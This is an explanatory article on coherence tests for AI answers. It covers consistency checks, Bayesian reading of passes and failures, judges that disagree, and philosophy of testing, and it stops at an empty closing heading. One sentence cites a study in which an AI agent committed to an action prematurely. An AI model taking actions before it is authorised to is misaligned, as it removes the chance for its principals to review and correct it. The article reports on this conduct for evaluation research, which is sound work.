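# What Failed and Passed Coherence Tests Show About AI Answers

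## What a coherence test checks

A coherence test is a way to find errors in an AI system's answers without an answer key. The tester asks the system two or more logically related questions, then checks whether its answers satisfy a relation that the true answers must satisfy. Researchers mostly run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They use them when nobody yet knows the right answer, as with forecasts of events several years away. Many authors call these tests "consistency checks". Software engineers use a related method, metamorphic testing, to check whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program.

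*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the method with a football forecast. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so Argentina's chance of surviving it must be at least as high as its chance of winning. If the model puts the chance of surviving at only 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The tester can't tell which from the two numbers alone, but can detect the error before any match is played and without an opinion about Argentina's team.

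### The general form

Fluri and colleagues state every such test as a pair of relations. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the questions, and y₁, y₂ and so on for their true answers, which the tester need not know. Whenever the relation P holds among the questions, the relation Q must hold among the true answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

In the World Cup case, P is the fact that a team cannot win the tournament (the event in x₁) without surviving the group stage (the event in x₂), and Q is the inequality y₁ ≤ y₂. A model f passes the test if its outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), … satisfy Q, and fails otherwise.

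If the outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q. Satisfying Q does not prove that the outputs are true, since false answers can satisfy it as well. Fluri and colleagues also point out that one counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, whereas proving that it is consistent on all inputs is hard for most properties.

Forecasts need more care, because the true answer to "Will Argentina win?" is yes or no, and 50% is neither. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a rule to meet two conditions. It must hold for every possible outcome of the events, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It must also hold for any "correct" forecast, meaning the forecast of someone who accurately accounts for whatever real chance the events contain. A probability is wrong, in this sense, if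 it differs from the one this forecaster would give, so a defeat for Argentina would not by itself make the 50% wrong.

### The main kinds

The table has one example of each main kind of test. The Senate and banana questions come from Fluri and colleagues, and the answers in the last column are only illustrations.

| Kind | Questions | Relation among true answers | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
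| Negation | Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035? Will half or less of it be women? | The two probabilities sum to 1 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Paraphrase | Will Cavendish bananas fall below 50% of global banana exports by 2035? The same question in other words | The two probabilities are equal | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Implication | Will Argentina win the World Cup? Will it survive the group stage? | The first probability is no higher than the second | 0.5 and 0.4 |
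| Conditional probability | Will Argentina reach the final? If it does, will it win? Will it win the World Cup? | The first probability times the second equals the third | 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 (the product is 0.3) |
| Repeated sampling | Is 1,001 a prime number? The identical question again | The two answers are the same | Yes, then no |

Negation, paraphrase, implication and conditional-probability tests change the question, while repeated sampling asks the same question several times and compares the answers. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in their review, *Consistency in Language Models*. Implication tests can also involve order in time. For example, the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. Paleka and colleagues list ten rules for forecasts, several of them about "and" and "or". One such rule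 is that the probability of two events both happening cannot be higher than the probability of either one. For exam questions, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, also shuffle the multiple-choice options and translate the question into other languages.

Testers must also decide whether to ask the questions in one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does both. Separate chats test whether a single probability distribution could account for all of a model's answers. A single chat is the weaker test because the model's earlier answers are in its context when it produces the later ones.

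Probabilities for exclusive outcomes that add up to 1.1 are a fault whatever happens later. A probability can be treated as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. An agent that gives 0.6 to one of two exclusive outcomes and 0.5 to the other should then be willing to buy both tickets for 1.10. If no third outcome is possible, the tickets pay exactly 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem says that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turns this theorem into a test. A computer searches for the most profitable sure bet against all of a model's answers together, rather than checking one rule after another. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's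 return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The two parts sum to only 0.7833, so buying a third of a ticket on each part and selling a third of a ticket on the whole yields a profit of about 0.011 in every possible outcome.

### Hard rules and soft rules

A hard rule holds for every set of true answers, while a soft rule only usually holds, so correct answers can break it. Fluri and colleagues mainly use hard rules. Every violation of a hard rule is a real error, but their tests may find fewer errors than looser ones would.

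Nearly all the rules in the table are hard in principle, but the tester has to write the questions in ordinary language, and two sentences may not have the relation the tester intended. This can happen even with negation. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) negated 48 real fact-checking claims, and they acknowledge that some of the negated versions differ from the originals in tense or modality (for example, "will" versus "might"). They therefore built a second test from 24 artificial worlds with exactly two possible outcomes each, such as a token that is either red or blue. The rule is hard in these worlds, and all three of the small models they tested still broke it. Paleka and colleagues use a language model to reject question pairs that are not true negations of each other.

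The problem is worse with paraphrases, because there are many ways to reword a question and most of them shift the meaning a little. To prevent this, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write the paraphrases and judge whether each asked for exactly the same information as the original. A second program checked that each version logically entailed the other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that both questions asked exactly the same thing in 92 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. That is good quality control, but in the few remaining pairs per hundred, a model might give two different answers and be right both times.

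Repeated sampling is soft for another reason. The question and its true answer stay the same, but the output varies because a language model typically picks each word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature governs how often it picks an unlikely word. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency because it makes the model produce words it would otherwise rarely pick. A forecaster that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next is not badly mistaken on either, as Paleka and colleagues note, and a sensible tester tolerates the gap. Their threshold for a negation failure corresponds to giving an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1.1 instead of 1. Open questions such as "Name a cause of the First World War" add a further difficulty because they have several right answers.

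The choice between single answers and averages also matters here. Imel and Qi imagine a model that answers either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance, both to a claim and to its negation. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1, but the sum of a single pair of answers differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. So the same model passes a negation test on its averages and often fails one on its individual answers. A tester can measure how much of the inconsistency is noise by repeating the same question. Fluri and colleagues asked their models identical questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations (gaps above 0.2) in their paraphrase test.

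### Three claims a tester may care about

A tester may want to establish that one answer is right, that a set of answers is right, or that the model is reliable, meaning that it would answer questions of this sort correctly however they were worded. These claims are easy to confuse.

When a model's answers break a hard rule, at least one of them must be wrong, but the answer the tester cares about may still be right. A single right answer, however, doesn't make a model reliable. Faghih and colleagues put reworded factual and mathematical questions to 13 older models, including GPT-4.1. Paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. They therefore count the questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording separately from those it answers correctly in every wording.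 Reliability can also vary with the form of the question. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of its families of related logic questions, but on only 50% of those with one negation nested inside another.

Freedom from contradiction establishes none of the three claims, and a small example makes this plain. Take three yes-or-no questions about the 2026 World Cup: did Argentina survive the group stage, did it reach the final, and did it win? There are eight possible sets of answers. A team cannot win without reaching the final, or reach the final without surviving the group stage, and these two rules leave four sets standing:

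- yes, yes, yes
- yes, yes, no
- yes, no, no
- no, no, no

Only "yes, yes, no" is true, because Argentina won its group and lost the final 1–0 to Spain, as PBS News reported in *PHOTOS* (2026). The rules exclude four of the seven false sets and allow the other three.

The number of false but coherent sets of answers grows quickly with the number of questions. If a tester asks ten unrelated yes-or-no questions and the negation of each, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, a little over a million. The ten negation rules exclude 99.9% of them, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets remain, and 1,023 of those are false.

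A model that answers with probabilities can be coherent and wrong even more easily. One that assigns 0.5 to every claim and its negation never fails a negation test, as Imel and Qi observe, but its answers carry no information. At the other extreme, Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster is coherent no matter which events the tester asks about.

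### Odds, Bayes' rule and the error rates

Some wrong answers pass a coherence test and some right answers fail, so a result is only evidence about whether an answer is right. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a result should change the probability that the answer is right. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. For example, an 80% chance of being right gives odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or 4 to 1.

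Bayes' rule, in the form that Filbry and colleagues use, says that the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Apply this once to the hypothesis that an answer is right and once to the hypothesis that it is wrong:

p(right | evidence) ∝ p(evidence | right) × p(right)

p(wrong | evidence) ∝ p(evidence | wrong) × p(wrong)

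The vertical bar means "given". Both lines have the same constant of proportionality, so it cancels when one divides the first line by the second:

p(right | evidence) / p(wrong | evidence) = [p(evidence | right) / p(evidence | wrong)] × [p(right) / p(wrong)]

The new odds that an answer is right equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. If the old odds are 4 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 3, the new odds are 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

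The evidence from a coherence test is a pass or a failure, and two rates determine how probable each result is. Suppose a tester runs the same test on 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones.

- The detection rate, d, is the probability that the test fails when the answer under examination is wrong. If 30 of the 100 wrong answers fail, d = 0.30.
- The miss rate, 1 − d, is the probability that a wrong answer passes. Here 70 of the 100 pass, so 1 − d = 0.70.
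- The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the test fails although the answer under examination is right. If 5 of the 100 right answers fail, f = 0.05.

Soft rules cause some false alarms, but they can also occur under a hard rule because a test involves more than one answer. Suppose a model correctly answers that Argentina reached the final, then answers that it did not survive the group stage. The test fails even though the answer about the final is right. The false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on how often the model gets the companion questions wrong. Under a hard rule, it falls to zero only if the test is used to judge whether the whole set of answers is right, since a set of true answers cannot break such a rule.

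## How far one failure or one pass should move belief

### The two likelihood ratios

The detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f are all that Bayes' rule needs to turn a test result into new odds. A wrong answer fails with probability d and a right answer with probability f, so a failure is d/f times as probable if the answer is wrong as if it is right. By the same reasoning, a pass is (1 − f)/(1 − d) times as probable if the answer is right. Therefore:

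After a failure: new odds of error = (d / f) × old odds of error

After a pass: new odds of correctness = [(1 − f) / (1 − d)] × old odds of correctness

In the earlier example, a failure multiplies the odds of error by 0.30/0.05 = 6, while a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. If the tester initially gave the answer a 70% chance of being right, a failure lowers that to 28% and a pass raises it to 76%.

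If d and f are equal, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the result is not evidence either way. This happens in a negation test of the model that gives 0.5 to everything. A test is useful only if d is greater than f.

When the tester applies a hard rule and judges the whole set of answers together, f is zero. A failure then reduces the probability that the whole set is right to zero, whatever it was before. A pass multiplies the odds that the set is right by 1/(1 − d). The table shows what this does to a set that had a 70% chance of being right.

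| Detection rate d | Pass multiplies the odds by | Chance of a pass beforehand | Probability that the set is right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 98.5% | 71.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 85% | 82.4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% | 95.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 70.3% | 99.6% |

A tester who finds a contradiction under a hard rule doesn't need to know d, because the conclusion is the same in every row. Without d, though, a pass tells the tester almost nothing. The rule alone doesn't determine d, because d also depends on which mistakes the model makes.

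The two rules for the three World Cup questions exclude four of the seven false sets of answers. If a model that errs is equally likely to give any of the seven, d is 4/7, and a pass raises belief from 70% to about 84%. But suppose the model's only mistake is to name the wrong winner of the final, so that it answers "yes, yes, yes" whenever it errs. That set breaks neither rule, so d is zero and a pass leaves belief at 70%. Because the questions and rules are the same in both cases, the tester has to measure d on questions with known answers to find out which case applies.

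### Why an expected pass changes little

Every right answer either passes or fails, so the probability that an answer is right splits into two parts:

p(right) = p(pass) × p(right | pass) + p(fail) × p(right | fail)

The tester's probability before the test should equal the average of the two probabilities they might hold after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If both results would raise the tester's confidence, the tester should have been more confident to begin with.

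Rearranging the equation gives the size of the change:

rise after a pass = [p(fail) / p(pass)] × fall after a failure

In the first row of the table, a failure would lower belief by 70 percentage points but has a probability of only 1.5%. A pass has a probability of 98.5%, so it can raise belief by only 70 × 0.015/0.985, or about 1.1 points.

The equation also sets an upper limit on the probability after a pass, and this limit requires neither d nor f. A failure cannot lower the probability by more than its starting value, so the probability after a pass cannot exceed p(right)/p(pass). If a tester gives an answer a 70% chance of being right and a 95% chance of passing, a pass can raise the chance that it is right to at most 73.7%. The tester can estimate the chance of a pass from the model's record on similar questions, without an answer key.

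Fluri and colleagues provide such a record for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. They took 400,000 positions and swapped the two sides, giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White, which should leave the evaluation for the player to move unchanged. The engine's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and those of the original and swapped positions differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. If a tester counts only those cases as failures, a pass has a probability of 99.6% and can raise a 70% belief in the engine's evaluations of a similar position to 70.3% at most.

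A high pass rate may mean that the model is nearly always right. If so, the tester should have started well above 70%, and the model's general accuracy, rather than this particular pass, would justify the higher figure.

### When a failure outweighs a pass

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass if it multiplies the odds by a larger factor in its own direction:

d/f > (1 − f)/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by f(1 − d), which is positive whenever both ratios are finite, gives d(1 − d) > f(1 − f). Moving everything to one side and factorising gives:

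(d − f)(1 − d − f) > 0

In a useful test d is greater than f, so the first bracket is positive. The inequality holds exactly when the second bracket is also positive, that is, when f < 1 − d. So a failure outweighs a pass if and only if the false-alarm rate is below the miss rate. A useful test cannot meet this condition if f is one half or more, because d would have to be both below one half and above f.

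A hard rule applied to a whole set meets the condition whenever some wrong sets pass, because f is zero and the miss rate is not. Most real coherence tests probably meet it too, because they pass wrong answers more often than they fail right ones. But a test can have the opposite error rates, in which case it doesn't meet the condition.

Suppose a tester compares one answer with twenty related answers and counts any contradiction as a failure. Nearly every wrong answer contradicts at least one of the twenty, so d = 0.99. But the model also gets some of the related questions wrong, so 30% of right answers fail too, and f = 0.3. A failure now multiplies the odds of error by only 3.3, while a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.7/0.01 = 70. If the answer had a 70% chance of being right before the test, a failure lowers that to 41% and a pass raises it to 99.4%. The tester should therefore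 treat a pass as strong evidence that the answer is right and a failure as a reason to look more closely.

Testers can also deliberately move towards this reversed case by loosening a hard rule. The looser rule raises more false alarms, so Fluri and colleagues suggest that a person could check the violations it finds.

These comparisons all concern the factor by which the odds change. The change in percentage points also depends on the tester's starting probability. With the ratio of 6 from the first example, a failure lowers an answer's chance of being right from 70% to 28%, or from 95% to 76%.

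### Which of the answers is wrong

A negation pair with yes-or-no answers is the simplest case for working out which answer is likely to be wrong. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, exactly one of the two answers is wrong.

Suppose each of two answers has a 90% chance of being right, and let w be the chance that both are wrong. Each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the chance that only the first is wrong is 0.1 − w, and likewise for the second. The chance that both are right is therefore 0.8 + w.

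| Case | Probability | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 0.8 + w | Pass |
| Only the first right | 0.1 − w | Failure |
| Only the second right | 0.1 − w | Failure |
| Both answers wrong | w | Pass |

The two cases that produce a contradiction are equally likely, so after a contradiction each answer has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the value of w. The tester now knows that the pair contains an error, but is less sure about each answer than before, when each had a 90% chance of being right.

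After a pass, the probability that a given answer is right is the share of passes in which both are right:

p(right | pass) = (0.8 + w) / (0.8 + 2w)

If the model's errors on the two questions are independent, w is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the result is 98.8%. At w = 0.05 it is 94.4%. If the model gets both questions wrong whenever it gets one wrong, w is 0.1 and the result is 90%, so the tester has learned nothing. For example, a model whose training data contain a popular misconception may well affirm the false claim and deny its negation, giving two answers that are coherent but wrong.

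The value of w affects how much a pass should move belief, but not how much a failure should. For a single answer in this pair, d is (0.1 − w)/0.1 and f is (0.1 − w)/0.9. Their ratio is 9 for every w below 0.1, so a contradiction multiplies the odds of error by 9. A pass divides those odds by (0.8 + w)/(9w), which is also 9 when the errors are independent but falls to 1.9 at w = 0.05 and to 1 at w = 0.1. A failure and a pass are therefore equally strong evidence if the model's errors are independent, and a failure is stronger if the errors coincide more often than that. The tester can work out the effect of a contradiction from the accuracy of the answers alone, but for a pass also needs to know how often the errors coincide, which is much harder to find out.

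To locate the error, a tester needs information from outside the contradiction, such as a difference in how reliable the two answers are. If the first answer has a 95% chance of being right and the second has a 70% chance, with independent errors, a contradiction lowers those chances to 89% and 11%, so the second answer is probably the wrong one. The same reasoning applies if a model handles plainly worded questions better than negated ones, as some of the models described earlier do.

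A third answer can also help the tester judge which of two contradictory answers is right. Suppose the tester also asks about a paraphrase of the claim, which the model again gets right 90% of the time, and that errors in the three answers are independent. If two answers imply that the claim is true and one implies that it is false, the majority is right with 90% probability. This is the same as the probability for a single answer, because the two contradictory answers cancel out and leave only the third as evidence. If the errors aren't independent, the probability may be lower, since the two answers that agree may share a mistake.

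Direct knowledge of the subject can show which of the inconsistent answers is wrong. Fluri and colleagues report a position from a master-level game in which the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate for Black was 0%. A player's best move should leave the estimate roughly unchanged, so at least one of the first estimate, the recommended move and the second estimate was wrong. A chess player can see that the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate, which means that the move was a blunder and the second estimate was sound. The original 68% could still have been sound if Black had a better move, but checking that takes further analysis.

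### Judges who disagree

The same reasoning applies when the answers come from different models. Developers often use a language model as a "judge" to grade the outputs of other models. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a way to check these judges using only their disagreements. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would give every judge at least that accuracy. The alarm is "no-knowledge" because it requires neither an understanding of the test nor the correct answers.

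Take two judges who each mark the same 100 pieces of work as correct or incorrect, and who disagree on 30 of them. There are only two possible marks, so exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30. On the other 70, the judges are either both right or both wrong. If they are both wrong on s items, then:

total errors of the two judges = 30 + 2s

The two judges made at least 30 errors in total, so at least one of them made 15 or more and is at most 85% accurate. A user who requires 90% accuracy from each judge can therefore be certain, without checking any items, that at least one falls short.

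The alarm does not show which judge is worse. The 30 errors might be split evenly, or one judge might be perfect and the other 70% accurate. The absence of an alarm does not show that the judges are accurate, either. A user who requires only 80% accuracy gets no alarm, but the judges' average accuracy is 85% minus one percentage point for every item they both get wrong. If they both get 40 items wrong, their average accuracy is 45%.

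The more often the judges disagree, the more narrowly the user can bound their average accuracy. If they disagree on 30 of 100 items, their average accuracy must lie between 15% and 85%. If they disagreed on all 100, exactly one judge would be wrong on each item, and the average would be 50%. If they agreed on everything, the average could be anything from 0 to 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that logical consistency can never show that judges who agree are correct.

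The alarm in the paper uses only how often each judge gave each mark, so it can miss a great deal. Two judges who each call ten items a win for the first model and ten a tie have identical totals, even if they disagreed on all twenty items. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that an item-by-item comparison would catch these disagreements.

The published demonstration needs a correction. Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders pick the better of two chatbot outputs or declare a tie. In their combined vote, MT-Bench's authors preferred the first output 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and declared 3 ties. There are 351 ways to divide the 25 correct grades among the three options, and the method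 computes how accurate the two graders could be under each. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm goes off whenever the graders are required to be more than 46% accurate on every type of grade.

The counts support only a weaker alarm, with a threshold of about 67%. Suppose the correct grades were 6 wins for the first output, 15 for the second and 4 ties. GPT-4 could then be right on 4, 15 and 3 of these, and the authors on 5, 10 and 4, so both could be at least two-thirds right on every type. They could not both be more than two-thirds right on every type. That would allow at most 5 wins for the first output, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. Similar limits allow at most 14 wins for the second output and 4 ties, which makes 23 comparisons instead of the actual 25.

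Even a correct threshold sets only an upper limit on how good the graders can be. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared GPT-4's grades with human experts' votes, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties.

An earlier paper by Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, acknowledges that such an alarm cannot detect the failure if all the judges fail in the same way. It proposes using enough judges that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once. That helps only if the judges' errors differ, and they may not differ. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the language-model judges approved between 9 and 11 of the 11 cases in which human reviewers confirmed that an AI agent had committed to an action prematurely.

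Agreement can still be evidence, though not proof. Two judges who are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no items follow the same arithmetic as the negation pair. If they agree, their shared answer is 98.8% likely to be right when their errors are independent, and 90% likely when they always err together. Becoming more confident because they agree therefore means assuming that they don't always err together, which the agreement itself cannot confirm.

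### Popper's asymmetry and Duhem's objection

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar contrast between failing and passing. Karl Popper observed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no number of individual observations can prove a universal law, but a single one can contradict it. If the law implies a certain observation and that observation is false, it follows deductively that the law is false.

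A contradiction under a hard rule refutes a set of answers by the same deduction. The claim that a model is coherent on all possible questions is even closer to Popper's case because it is universal.

Popper also argued that the more a statement rules out, the more it conveys about the world. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing, so no weather can count against it or in its favour. A coherence test with a very low detection rate has nearly the same defect, because almost any wrong answer would pass it.

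The main objection to this picture comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes his argument that a physicist can never test one hypothesis on its own, only a whole group of them. When the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. In a coherence test, the group includes the model's answers and everything the tester took for granted. For example, the two questions may not have the logical relation the tester intended, or the software that extracts a yes or no from the model's reply may have misread it. There may also be no single right answer, a possibility Corrada-Emmanuel raises about MT-Bench, where human experts agree with one another only about 80% of the time.

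This objection matters most for tests that rarely detect errors. Suppose that 5% of a tester's question pairs do not have the intended relation, and that correct answers to such a pair break the rule half the time. The false-alarm rate is then 0.025 rather than zero, even when the tester judges the whole set. If the answers start with a 70% chance of being right, a failure lowers that chance to 10% when d = 0.5, but only to 54% when d = 0.05. At d = 0.05, real contradictions are so rare that badly written questions cause more than half of the failures. Failing a hard rule is therefore conclusive only to the extent that the tester can be sure of having applied the rule correctly.

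Popper anticipated a version of this objection. He admitted that a theory can always, logically, be rescued from a failed prediction by adding a new assumption or changing a definition, but he replied that scientific method should forbid such rescues and expose the theory to refutation in every way it can. The equivalent for a coherence test is to settle what the questions mean and how to read the replies before seeing the results. A tester who scrutinises the wording only after a failure can explain away every contradiction. Checking a suspicious pair is still reasonable, as long as pairs that passed get the same scrutiny. The artificial worlds Imel and Qi built also help, because they leave much less room for doubt about whether the rule applies.

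### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed Popper's idea of a severe test into a requirement for evidence. *How to Tell What's True about Statistical Inference* (Mayo, 2018) starts with a minimal version, in which a result is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim and had little or no capacity to find flaws in it. The stronger version adds that a claim gains support when it survives a test highly capable of finding its flaws.

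In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that for a claim to pass a severe test, it must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would not have passed so well if it were false. For a coherence test with only two possible results, that probability is the detection rate, d. A pass at d = 0.05 is therefore close to no test at all, while a pass at d = 0.99 is severe.

Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Mayo notes that physicists thought the Higgs particle probable well before they regarded it as well tested, around 2012. A claim can also be well tested without being probable. Suppose a set of answers has a 1% chance of being right and then passes a hard test with d = 0.99. The pass is severe and multiplies the odds by 100, but the answers still have only about a 50% chance of being right. To decide whether to rely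 on an answer, a tester needs the starting probability as well as the severity of the test.

Mayo argues, against some Bayesian statisticians, that a likelihood ratio can strongly favour a hypothesis that the data have hardly tested. One of her examples compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. Yet the observation hardly tests the 90% figure, because it fits many other percentages equally well. A tester similarly overstates what a pass shows by measuring the detection rate d only on careless slips, which are easy to catch. If the test catches 90% of slips but none of the errors that a model repeats in every wording, and a third of the model's errors are of the repeated kind, the true detection rate is 0.6. A pass then raises belief in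 an answer from 70% to 85%, whereas the tester would have claimed 96%.

Her other complaint is that researchers can make a weak result look impressive by trying many analyses and reporting only the successful one. Suppose a hard test has d = 0.5, so that a single pass raises belief from 70% to 82%. A tester runs five such tests, whose results for a wrong set of answers are independent, and reports a pass if any of the five succeeds. A wrong set then has a 97% chance of passing at least one test, so the detection rate of the whole procedure is only about 3%, and the reported pass raises belief from 70% to just under 71%. Bayes' rule also gives this answer, as long as the tester applies it to the whole procedure and not just to the one test reported.

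## Why many passes can add little

### Independent tests

A tester can also run several tests, report all of them, and accept a set of answers only if it passes every one. At best this works extremely well. Suppose each test catches half of the wrong sets, and passing one test makes a wrong set no more likely to pass the next. A wrong set then passes all n tests with probability:

miss rate = (1/2)ⁿ

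The miss rate is 1/32 after five tests and less than one in a million after twenty. Under hard rules, n passes therefore multiply the odds that the set is right by 2ⁿ, so a belief of 90% rises to 94.7% after one pass and 99.7% after five.

Language models probably don't meet the condition that makes this work. A slip in one answer will usually conflict with the other answers, but a misconception can produce wrong answers that fit together, as in the earlier negation pair. If a set of answers contains errors but has passed one test, it is more likely to reflect such a misconception, and so more likely to pass the next test.

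### A ceiling on what passes are worth

A simple model, offered as an illustration and not as a published result, shows how much this matters. Suppose a share s of wrong sets is systematic, meaning that the errors fit together so well that none of the tester's tests can catch them. Each test catches any other wrong set with probability d, independently of the other tests. The rules are hard, so a right set always passes. Then:

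miss rate after n tests = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not change. Passing all n tests multiplies the odds that the set is right by 1 divided by the miss rate, so no number of passes can multiply them by more than 1/s.

The table shows the probability that a set is right after it passes n tests, for a starting belief of 90% and d = 0.5.

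| Tests passed | No systematic errors (s = 0) | s = 0.05 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 93.6% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.4% | 93.8% |

At s = 0.6, five passes raise the tester's confidence almost to the ceiling, and the next fifteen add about a tenth of a percentage point. A tester who ignores systematic errors would estimate a 0.35% chance of error after five passes, but the actual chance is 6.4%, about 18 times as high.

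Later passes add little because the early tests remove the errors that tests can catch. At s = 0.05, the first test catches 47.5% of wrong sets. The sixth catches only 19% of the wrong sets that passed the first five, and the eleventh catches less than 1% of those still left. The tests are the same throughout, but by then nearly all the remaining errors are systematic.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, derive a formula of the same form for a computer program that checks whether a large number is prime. Every prime passes each round of the Rabin–Miller test, and any other number fails each round with a probability of at least 3/4. Running 64 rounds should reduce the miss rate, the chance that a non-prime passes them all, to 2⁻¹²⁸, a common target in cryptography. But a memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues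 estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month in ordinary memory. From about the 21st round, such an error is more probable than a non-prime passing every round by luck, so further rounds achieve almost nothing, and the miss rate stays more than 2⁸⁰ times above the target.

The ceiling may be less rigid for a language model. If each test had a 1% chance of catching a systematic error, twenty passes would raise the 90% belief to 94.8% instead of 93.8%, and a hundred would raise it to 97.6%. That is still slow compared with adding a new kind of test that catches half of the systematic errors, which lowers s from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the original ceiling to 96.8% at once. Estimating s requires an answer key, because systematic errors by definition produce no failures to count.

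### The rule of three

The tests so far each examined one set of answers. To learn how reliable a model is, a tester would instead draw many sets of questions at random and test the answers to each. If every set passes, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on how common contradictions can be.

The rule comes from medical statistics, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If n patients have had the operation without that complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n.

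The derivation is short. Let v be the violation rate, the share of question sets on which the model's answers break the rule. The chance that n random sets all pass is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for v gives:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. If the true violation rate were 0.1% or more, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the rate is below 0.1% has passed a fairly severe test.

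The limit is not a best estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit out of caution may backfire when it is used in a further calculation. It recommends starting from everything already known about the risk and keeping the whole range of uncertainty. A tester who starts by considering every violation rate equally likely would expect a rate of 1/3,002 after 3,000 passes, about a third of the limit. A tester who knows how often similar models break the rule should start from that record instead.

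More importantly, the rule limits contradictions and not errors. Under a hard rule, a set fails only if it contains an error and the test catches it. If e is the share of sets that contain an error and d is now the detection rate for all wrong sets, then v = e × d, and the limit on errors is:

e < 3 / (n × d)

For 3,000 passes, this limit is 0.2% if d = 0.5 and 10% if d = 0.01. If d is 0.001 or lower, the limit is at least 100%, so the passes rule out nothing.

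Measuring d on another model, or on an earlier version of the same one, doesn't fully solve this. Suppose training a model to avoid contradictions removes its slips but leaves its misconceptions. Then d falls, because the remaining errors are the ones that pass. A tester who still uses the old figure will mistake the drop in contradictions for a proportional drop in errors. The sampling also matters, since three thousand passes on football questions are not a random sample of the model's answers to medical ones.

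### Lewis and BonJour on agreeing witnesses

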